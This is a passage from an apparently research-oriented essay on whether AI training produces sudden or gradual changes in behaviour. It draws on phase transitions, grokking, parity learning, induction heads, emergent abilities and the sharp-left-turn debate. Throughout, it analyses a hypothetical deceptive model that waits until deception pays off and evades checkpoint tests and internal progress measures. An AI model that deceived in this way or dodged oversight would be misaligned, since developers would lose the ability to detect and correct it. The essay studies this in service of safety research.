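where γ is the cost per unit of surface and *g* is the gain per unit of volume. Small crystals cost more than they release, so they melt again. Only a crystal that happens to grow past *r* = 2γ/*g* will keep growing, and to get there it must overcome an energy barrier of 16πγ³/(3*g*²).

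Doubling how far the water is below freezing roughly doubles *g*, which cuts the barrier to a quarter. The expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier, so if the barrier falls from 80 times the typical thermal energy to 20 times, the wait shrinks by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26. The water can therefore stay liquid through a long period of steady cooling and then freeze almost at once.

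Further training corresponds to the cooling, and random variation between batches or attempts corresponds to the jostling of the molecules. The analogy supports a rapid transition that comes late, at a moment nobody can predict exactly. It also weakens the hope that a dangerous strategy will appear first in a weak and visible form, because the weak forms of ice that appear in supercooled water are tiny and vanish before anyone sees them. A network may not face a barrier like the one to freezing. The two-action learner had none, and its cheating rate rose from the start.

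Some physical systems get stuck for much longer. In a spin glass, some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. Each spin points up or down, so three spins cannot all be opposite to one another. If all three pairs have lower energy when opposite, six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. A large spin glass has a huge number of nearly tied arrangements with energy barriers between them, and may move slowly from one to another for longer than any experiment lasts. If anything, this is an analogy for training that stalls.

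Chaos makes small differences grow gradually, so it isn't an example of either kind of sudden change. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather with 0.506 in place of 0.506127, and the new forecast soon bore no resemblance to the old one. Both simulations changed smoothly while the gap between them grew a little at each step. A gap of one millionth that doubles every ten steps reaches 1 after about 200 steps. If training worked this way, two almost identical runs could end up with different strategies even though each changed gradually. A developer who found deception and retrained from an earlier checkpoint might then get a different result by luck, and a first run without deception would be weaker evidence that a second would also be free of it.

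### A learner that really does jump

The theory of phase transitions applies directly to one simple learner, the binary perceptron. A perceptron is a single-layer network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples, and a "student" has to work out the teacher's weights from these labeled examples.

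Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that as the network becomes infinitely large, the error of the best possible student jumps to zero at about 1.249 examples per weight. This confirmed a prediction physicists had made decades earlier with methods they could not fully justify. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* likens the jump to a first-order transition in solid-state physics.

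We can see roughly why by counting rival students. If a student has 85% of its weights right, it agrees with the teacher on about 74.7% of random examples. With *N* weights and *n* examples, the expected number of such students that fit all the data is

(number of ways to choose which 15% of *N* weights are wrong) × 0.747^*n*

For 1,000 weights and 1,400 examples, this comes to about 40,000 students. With 1,500 examples, it comes to about one hundred-millionth of a student, so 100 more examples eliminate practically all of these students. The count puts the threshold too high, near 1.45 examples per weight, because a few unusual sets of examples inflate the average. The true threshold is lower but arises in a similar way, and according to *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem*, only the teacher's weights fit the data beyond it.

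Real perceptrons are finite, so their transition is not perfectly sharp. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proves a weaker result for finite networks. At 2.0821 examples per weight, a rival perceptron still has some chance of fitting the data, and that chance shrinks as the network grows.

The jump depends heavily on the weights being discrete. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) found that when the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights, the student's error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues also found a smooth improvement when they let the non-zero weights vary continuously. Large language models have weights that vary almost continuously, so the binary perceptron is not a close match.

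Continuous weights do not always prevent a jump, though. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* studies a student that learns from noisy examples under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The student's error changes continuously as the weight decay varies when there are few examples, but with more examples the student can switch discontinuously between a good solution and a poor one.

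In the binary perceptron, the number of examples stands in for training steps, but the theory compares the best possible students for different amounts of data rather than following one student through training. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed finds the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data are enough to identify the teacher, but no known efficient method can do it. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that a spin-glass state persists alongside the perfect solution over a range of example numbers, which is similar to supercooling.

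*Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* follows training step by step. The student perceptron's error falls faster than exponentially, and a student of finite size then reaches perfect learning. This supports a rapid transition in capability. The error could drop to zero in one step at the end, when the last wrong weight flips, but by then the student already makes few mistakes.

### Slow drift

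In 2026, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, offered a contrary analogy, suggesting that misalignment accumulates slowly, the way heat spreads. Heat spreads through a solid by many small exchanges of energy, and the distance it covers grows with the square root of time. If it takes a minute to spread one centimetre, it takes about 100 minutes to spread ten. If each training step is like one of these exchanges, we should not expect a one-step change or a rapid transition.

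A simple network can drift at random during training, like a particle in a gas. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, studied a student network whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. If it has fewer examples than weights, the data leave some combinations of weights unconstrained. When they added random noise to the training, those combinations wandered, and the student's error grew by 2*T*(1 − α)*t*, where *T* is the strength of the noise, α is the number of examples per weight and *t* is time. With *T* = 0.0001 and half as many examples as weights, the error rises by 0.1 after 1,000 units of time and by 0.2 after 2,000, on a scale where an untrained student scores 1. A model's aims might wander similarly wherever the training data don't constrain them.

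Slow drift would give developers time to react, but they could easily miss it. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers rises by 0.1 percentage points at each checkpoint. No single increase would look alarming, but after 100 checkpoints the rate would be ten points higher. To catch this, developers need to compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one as well as with the previous one.

The analogy also works badly if training rewards the misaligned behaviour. Heat spreads more slowly the further it goes, whereas the two-action learner cheated faster the more it had already cheated. Slow heating can also end in a sudden change, as when ice warms steadily to 0 °C and then melts. Slow drift in the aims of a planner that waits could likewise end in a sudden change.

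### Fossils and bacteria

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species change little for millions of years and that new ones appear in comparatively short bursts. Biologists still argue about how common this pattern, called punctuated equilibrium, is, but even its supporters think that a burst typically takes thousands of years or more. If a species forms over 50,000 years and then lasts for five million, its formation takes up about 1% of its history, but that is still 50,000 generations for an animal with a generation time of one year.

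If we compare generations to training steps, punctuated equilibrium describes a rapid transition. Fossils are like widely spaced checkpoints, so a change can look instantaneous because no fossil survives from the middle of it. The causes of rapid change in evolution probably don't apply to ordinary training, which has only one network, because Eldredge and Gould thought that new species usually arise in small, isolated populations.

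Biologists have watched a sudden change more closely in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, which contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population began to after about 31,500 generations.

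The team had frozen samples at different points, so they could rerun evolution from each one. Citrate use evolved again mostly in reruns from the later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely without visibly changing the bacteria's diet. The decisive mutation copied a gene for taking in citrate and placed the copy under a switch that is active in oxygen. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate. Further mutations improved their growth, and more than a thousand generations later the population grew several times larger.

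A single mutation did add a new capability here, but in a weak form that a direct test could have found. Someone watching only the size of the population would have noticed nothing until much later. The analogy to a one-step change in a network is also limited, because a mutation can copy a whole gene at once, whereas a gradient step makes small adjustments to existing weights. The long wait was not inevitable. Researchers at the University of Idaho reported in 2016 that citrate use evolved within 100 generations when they selected for it directly.

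### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses human evolution to argue that AI capabilities could take a "sharp left turn". *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his argument as a story about two learning processes. In outline:

1. Natural selection is a slow outer process that checks each organism only by whether it reproduces.
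2. A brain learns far faster within a single lifetime, almost without supervision from natural selection.
3. Language and culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, so the results began to accumulate.
4. Human abilities then grew explosively, and drives such as hunger and lust were no longer enough to keep people's behaviour in line with reproduction.
5. An AI system's own learning could likewise outrun its training, while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

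If the rise of farming is compared to AI training, each generation corresponds to a training step. People have farmed for around 10,000 years, or 500 generations of 20 years, which is about 3% of the time our species has existed. The change was fast on the scale of genetic evolution, but no single generation made all of it. Human genes also changed relatively little in that time. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a model that learns while running, with its weights fixed, rather than a jump between two training steps.

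The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, and that before culture, the results were lost at death. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of them, people accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as through genetic evolution. AI developers don't lose learning on this scale, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the weights. Pope argues that to recreate the human case, they would have to give an unsupervised inner learner about a billion times as much optimisation as the training process around it. He still thinks that AI progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research, but he expects this to be less abrupt and easier to manage.

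Kulveit replied that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to draw this conclusion. Animals could already pass on some of what they learned through imitation and parental teaching, so it is unclear that people suddenly removed a bottleneck. If the decisive event was a chance discovery that made many others possible, something similar might happen in AI. Kulveit's point weakens Pope's objection, but also Soares's argument, because it is hard to predict what AI systems will do from a cause that nobody understands.

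Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, reviewed the debate in January 2025 in *Sharp left turn discourse*. His version of the sharp left turn depends on the combined ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them without limit. People have had roughly the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help, whereas language models had improved because people gave them more layers, better data and new training methods. Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet have the full combination to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not show what would happen after the turn.

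A reader replied that performance rises slowly with computation, so if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should usually work on the next. Byrnes answered that he meant a system that improves through its own learning rather than from added computation. He thinks the change could happen within a single training run that uses a better algorithm, but he would bet on a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

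Pope's objection is weaker against Byrnes's argument than against Soares's, because developers might deliberately build a system that learns in this way. But Byrnes's argument includes no evidence that gradient descent would suddenly produce such a learner. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes a quantity called slack, which is how much an inner learner can develop before the outer process corrects it. Researchers could try to measure slack, possibly by counting the unsupervised internal computations between rewarded actions.

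### Warning signs before a transition

Some systems change in measurable ways before an abrupt transition. *Learning from the past* (2024) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed detecting this by checking whether measurements of the system start to vary more and whether each one resembles the previous one more closely.

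Suppose a quantity keeps a fraction φ of its distance from equilibrium at each step, and random noise then shifts it. Its variance is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − φ²). At φ = 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step, and the variance is 1.3 times that of the noise. At φ = 0.95, losing half takes between 13 and 14 steps, and the variance is more than ten times that of the noise. At φ = 1, the system no longer returns to equilibrium. If φ rises slowly, someone who measures the system often can see recovery slow and variance grow well before this point.

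Krogh and Hertz found critical slowing down in their linear student by exact calculation. Without noise, the student can learn the teacher's rule perfectly if α, the number of examples per weight, is greater than one, but the learning time is proportional to 1/(√α − 1)². This factor is 1 when α is 4, 100 when α is 1.21 and about 10,000 when α is 1.02. Because the amount of data is fixed within each run, developers would have to compare runs with different amounts of data to see the slowing, so it would not warn them of a change during one run. The result also concerns how well a very simple network learns, which is quite different from a change of strategy in a large one.

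Even outside AI, the warning signs of abrupt change often fail. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites studies that report systematic false alarms and limited success with data from lakes. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) cites conflicting evidence on epilepsy, with a 2019 study that found no critical slowing down before seizures and a 2020 study that proposes it as a marker of susceptibility to them. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) notes that slowing occurs before many phase transitions, but that variance and the similarity of successive measurements do not always reveal it.

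We shouldn't expect much warning before supercooled water freezes, because the liquid recovers from small disturbances until a large enough crystal happens to form. The two-action learner is also unsuitable, but because it never had a stable balance to lose and was moving slowly towards cheating all along. A strict planner that waits until deception is advantageous would show no extra variation in its behaviour before switching.

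Scientists have also begun to train neural networks to recognise approaching transitions in other systems. These detectors need many training examples. *Learning from the past* generates them from historical data on earlier transitions, and *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* reports that detectors trained on simple artificial data can work on much more complex cases. AI developers have no historical record of large models becoming deceptive. They could train a detector on small, closely observed networks that change strategy, but would still need to show that it works on a large model.

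## Experiments on small networks

Researchers can train a small network many times, save it at close intervals and analyse its internals afterwards, so small networks provide the most detailed records of how behaviour changes during training. Most of these records are about capabilities. They show how fast a network can learn something and whether its internals change before its behaviour does.

### Grokking

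In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For instance, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps round to 1. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained it on half of the table.

Within 1,000 steps the network was almost perfect on the training half, but only because it had memorised the answers. On the other half it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking.

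The rise looks sudden in the published graph because the time axis is logarithmic, which makes the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The rise took up to 900,000 steps, or 90% of the run. *Evidence Sets* cited grokking as a shift "in a short time", but in this run the rise was slow and came after a long delay, and a developer testing every 1,000 steps could have observed the whole rise.

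Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They found that the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another table, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the network improved on both halves closer to the same time.

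Later work found grokking outside arithmetic too. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no layers. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that grokking experiments differ from the training of large language models in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the pressure towards small weights. They report that nobody has yet shown that the numerical results carry over.

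### Inside a grokking network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokking network was doing while its test results stayed flat. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training ran for 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

The finished network added numbers by rotation. We can picture a clock face with 113 hours. To add 100 and 50, we turn the hand by 100 hours and then by 50, and it stops at 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network converted the two inputs *a* and *b* into angles, combined them with trigonometric identities, and gave each possible answer *c* a score of

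cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This score is highest when *c* is correct. The frequency *k* is the number of times the hand goes round as we count through all 113 numbers. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998 and the right one gets 1. The network widened this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

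Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by editing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. They then went back to earlier checkpoints with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The run had three stages before it settled:

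- **Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400).** The network learned its training examples by heart. Removing the five frequencies made little difference, because it was not yet using them.
- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400).** The network gradually built the rotation method and came to rely on it for the training examples. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
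- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000).** The network shed what it had memorised, and its test loss suddenly dropped.

The visible change therefore came after the network had already built the general method. Suppose, as a made-up example, that on a new sum the rotation method adds 5 to the score of the right answer, while leftovers from memorisation add 8 to the score of a wrong one, so the network answers wrongly. If the amount added by the leftovers shrinks steadily from 8 to 4, the network switches to the right answer when it falls below 5, even though nothing inside the network changed abruptly.

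Cleanup took 4,600 steps, or 11.5% of the run, so the transition was fairly rapid but not instantaneous. Testing every 1,000 steps would have caught it in progress four or five times, but would have revealed nothing during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation.

Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it once both work. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

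Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Vikrant Varma and others that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. A network can therefore lose a general solution during training, even after that solution has passed every test.

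### Learning parities

A flat loss can hide progress even if the network has nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with a fresh batch at every step. The correct label is the product of the numbers at a few secret positions. If three positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible combinations, and a guess that gets even one position wrong predicts the label no better than a coin toss. A learner that guesses combinations therefore gets no feedback when a guess is partly right.

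The experiments covered many kinds of network, from single neurons to small transformers, on strings of up to 30 numbers with two to four relevant positions. Every kind could learn the task within 100,000 steps, though not in every trial, and a few needed larger batches. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. For two kinds of network, the error fell steadily from the start.

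Two results suggest that the network does not search at random until it succeeds. A random search would sometimes finish early, but none of a million trials did. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar times, even when they were trained on different batches.

The hidden progress is easiest to see in the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. Suppose the strings have 51 positions and only two of them determine the label. This neuron cannot compute the label, but the slope of its loss with respect to each weight already shows which two positions matter. Averaged over all strings, the slope is about 0.056 for the two relevant weights and 0.001 for the rest. An estimate from a single example has a random error of about 0.7, which is much larger than the difference between those slopes. Averaging over 10,000 examples reduces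 the error to 0.007, which is small enough to identify the two relevant weights.

With one example per step and a low learning rate, the relevant weights therefore separate from the others over thousands of steps while the error rate barely changes, but with 10,000 examples per step they separate in a single step. Barak and colleagues note that, for the networks in one of their theorems, the correct positions similarly emerge in one step at the very large batch size the theorem requires, although the network needs more steps before it answers accurately.

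This is a one-step change inside a network, but not yet in its behaviour. It complicates Hubinger's hope that huge batches would make constant inspection practical by reducing the number of steps, because in the parity task a large batch also makes all the hidden progress happen in one step. An overseer who compares the network before and after each update therefore sees no intermediate stage.

Barak and colleagues also found a simple progress measure, the furthest that any weight has moved from its starting value. It grew during the plateau and could distinguish a network learning the task from one training on noise.

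### Induction heads

Language models also go through a rapid transition early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers and found this transition in models of every size with more than one layer. During it, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning.

The researchers think that much of this ability comes from induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and a later sentence begins with "Mrs". An attention head in an early layer has marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the word with that mark and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This works for names that did not appear in training.

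Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. This score changed sharply while the induction heads were forming, but the overall loss showed only a small bump. Barez and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, so the transition took up about half of the training done by the time it ended.

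There is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models, where removing them greatly reduced in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues redesigned the models so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

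Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and others in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp overall change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. Theories that describe when a transition will come are rare, and this one covers only a much simpler system than a real language model.

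This transition also matters for safety because in-context learning is one way a model can later change its behaviour without a training step.

### Grammar and chess

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar transition in BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by guessing hidden words in a text. The researchers set up runs of a million steps and analysed the first 300,000. The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, an interval equal to 1% of the planned run.

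During this fall, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the model then became better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. For example, it more often preferred "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". The internal change came first, as in grokking, but here it was abrupt too.

A steady process can look like a jump if the weights move further per step for a while. The learning rate did not cause such a speed-up here, because it had stopped rising at step 10,000 and was falling slowly. Chen and colleagues also replotted their results against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the total distance they had travelled, and the jumps remained in every plot. The same amount of movement was therefore changing the model's behaviour more, as the first-order formula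 predicts when an output's slopes are steep.

This check is fairly convincing, but the researchers could measure the distance travelled only in straight lines between saved checkpoints, so they would have missed any back-and-forth movement in between. They also can't say how much of the change happened in any one step, because of the spacing between checkpoints. They did rule out the possibility that the jump came from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, since it was still clear when they used the model's probabilities instead. They accept that a different design or different training settings might remove such jumps altogether.

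Researchers tested whether the grammatical heads mattered by penalising the model for paying attention to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the penalised model judged 67% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the normal model and 50% for guessing. The structure therefore seems to help a model learn grammar, but across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, those with stronger grammatical structure were no better at grammar.

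Larger systems have also learned in bursts. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Thomas McGrath and others of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The study found that AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and rediscovered much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The result on openings is closer to strategy than most of the results here, because it concerns which moves the program chose. But both bursts lasted tens of thousands of steps, so tests every 1,000 steps would have measured the program at least 20 times during each.

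### Whether two copies of a run end up in the same place

Researchers have also tested whether training is chaotic, meaning that nearly identical runs drift apart. They copy a partly trained network and continue training both copies on different random batches. Then they mix the weights of the two finished networks in various proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If none of the mixtures is much worse than the originals, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually treat them as versions of one solution. A rise in loss between the two networks is called a barrier.

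Two networks can behave the same even if there is a barrier between them. Suppose a network's output is *w*₁ × *w*₂ and the target is 1. One copy might end with both weights at 1 and the other with both at −1. Both copies output 1, but halfway between them both weights are 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 1. Barez and colleagues describe a conjecture by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others that a barrier indicates different internal mechanisms once we allow for equivalent arrangements of the weights. They add that two networks without a barrier may still work differently.

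In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used this test to find out when the random choice of batches stops mattering. When they made the copies at the start of training, copies of ordinary-sized image classifiers usually ended up with a barrier between them. The barrier disappeared if they made the copies after about 3% of training for a small classifier, or about 20% for a larger one.

In 2025, Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues studied what they call the butterfly effect by making tiny changes to the weights of otherwise identical training runs. During an early chaotic phase, even extremely small changes reliably sent the runs towards different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued.

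These results are mildly reassuring about the later part of a run, when ordinary differences in batches seldom lead to a separate solution. But they apply to training that continues with the same goal and the same kind of data. A language model usually goes through several stages of training with different goals, and a new stage could make solutions reachable that the earlier test didn't cover.

The grammar experiment shows that timing can also matter later in training. When Chen and colleagues penalised grammatical attention, BERT switched at around step 6,000 to an alternative strategy, which probably relied more on meaning across long stretches of text. If they removed the penalty at step 3,000, the grammatical heads still appeared, and the model was slightly better than normal after 100,000 steps. If they removed it much later, the sharp rise in grammatical structure never happened. The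 worst models came from removing the penalty during the switch to the alternative strategy. The intervention was a deliberate change to the training goal, not a tiny random disturbance, but the result could matter to developers who want to correct a model in the middle of a transition.

Different runs of the same language model tend to develop in similar ways. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Oskar van der Wal and others in which most capabilities appeared at similar stages whatever the random starting point, though a few runs differed substantially. A developer could therefore use one run to judge when to look more closely at the next, but could not rely on the next run following the same course.

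### Whether hidden progress rescues gradual change

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not really a sudden shift, because the network builds its general method gradually. Someone who believes in gradual change could say the same of parity learning and argue that the change only looks abrupt from outside. If that is right, the gradual-change assumption would still hold for what happens inside networks, and developers could test networks' internals instead of their behaviour.

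Nanda and colleagues found their measures by studying the finished network. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using, and 56 distinct frequencies allow about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Someone watching the run at step 5,000 would not have known which set to track, or even that the network would use frequencies at all.

Some measures require less knowledge but are less informative. In the grokking run, anyone could have measured the total size of the weights, which fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, but that fall doesn't show what the network is learning. The movement of the weights was meaningful in parity learning because the network had only one thing to learn, whereas a large language model learns many things at once. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the network concentrated on a few frequencies, without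 specifying which ones. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning.

Even the best measures did not show when behaviour would change, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen. An overseer could see restricted loss falling and still not know whether test loss would drop in 500 steps or 5,000.

Researchers can make better use of hidden progress once they have seen what it leads to. After they learned what an induction head does, they could test for one in any transformer by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. They then checked whether, during the second copy, a head attends to the token that came next in the first and helps to predict it. Developers could perhaps do the same for a dangerous capability if they had first seen it form in a small or well-contained model. This would work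 only if the next model built the capability in a similar way, and developers would have to test their measure on runs whose outcome they did not already know.

Barez and colleagues find that almost all the evidence so far falls short of this. Work from 2025, for example, found that language models form circuits for recalling facts during a plateau, before their factual knowledge improves. In nearly all such cases, researchers found the early sign by going back over saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues also report that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory, to predict a transition in advance.

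These experiments also followed networks that were building something new, which takes time and produces detectable changes along the way. The planner that waits until deception is worthwhile already has everything it needs to deceive, and only its estimate of success has to cross a threshold. A measure that tracks the growth of a new circuit could stay flat throughout that switch.

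## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

The best-known examples of sudden change in large language models come from charts that compare finished models of different sizes. The smaller GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. Each point on these charts is a separate model, so they can't show whether the 13-billion-weight version learned arithmetic gradually or within a few hundred training steps.

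These comparisons are therefore evidence about the claim that each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the one before, not about entry B1 in *Evidence Sets*. They still matter for safety because developers plan tests and safeguards for the next model based on what they saw in the last one.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's safety strategy depends on this kind of planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists approximate continuity as one of five core assumptions. Under this assumption, general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

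Approximate continuity does not limit how fast capability can rise over calendar time. Suppose capability rises one point whenever the inputs double. If they double every year, capability rises one point a year. If AI systems take over much of the research and the inputs start to double every month, it rises 12 points a year. Approximate continuity holds in both cases, because each doubling still adds one point, but in the second case developers have a twelfth of the time to react to each point. Shah and colleagues think such an acceleration is plausible, and they expect safety work to need a lot of help from AI to keep up.

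If capabilities rise smoothly with the inputs, developers can test their safety methods on each model and discover mistaken assumptions as they go. Their methods need to work only on systems they can foresee over the next few increases in scale, not on an arbitrarily powerful system. For example, they can strengthen a sandbox before the model inside it is likely to be able to copy its own weights out. Shah and colleagues also want companies to release models in stages, because users will probably find abilities that the company missed.

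They can tolerate some sudden improvements, provided that these are:

- not too large, so that no model goes from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump
- not too frequent, so that developers can afford to deal with each surprise
- not too general, so that a model which suddenly gets better at one thing is still held back by its other weaknesses.

Four claims support the assumption:

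1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve.
2. General capabilities, measured on broad benchmarks, have not tended to jump.
3. Jumps on narrow tasks do occur, but performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one increase in scale.
4. The specific reasons people give for expecting a future jump are weak.

Shah and colleagues consider this evidence relatively robust, though they warn that no theory rules out a jump. All four claims are about what models can do, so the planner that waits until deception is worthwhile could satisfy every condition on the list and still reverse its strategy.

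### Continuous curves and discrete releases

Kulveit, whose tripwire example relied on continuity within a training run, thinks that differing intuitions about continuity lie behind a large share of disagreements about AI safety. People who expect a true jump tend to divide AI systems into weak ones that can't kill anyone but can't help much with alignment, and strong ones that could help but will kill everyone if misaligned. On this view, experience with weak systems is a poor guide to strong ones. People who expect continuity think there will be systems in between, which would give researchers more than one try at alignment. Researchers might use each aligned system to help align a slightly more capable successor.

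He doubts that individual findings will change many minds, because he thinks these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observation. His example is Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by late 2021 had discussed the matter for years without getting much closer to agreement. He also doesn't think continuity would make AI safe, because people could align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

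One reader objected that AI progress is discrete anyway, since nobody built a continuous series of models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the two sides can therefore only disagree about how big the gaps are. This seems largely right, and Shah and colleagues' conditions are in effect limits on the size of the gaps. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so each step up multiplied the size by about eight. Developers can train models of intermediate size to see what happens in between, if they are willing to pay for them.

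### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks that no model below a certain size seemed able to do. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical chart, performance stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises well above it.

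The size at which performance improves sharply varies between model families. Three-digit arithmetic improved in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights, but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. On a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher did no better than guessing, while the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how such charts can mislead developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. But one generation later, PaLM beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much computation, so GPT-3's failure did not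 show that such models could not do the task.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^10.

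| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

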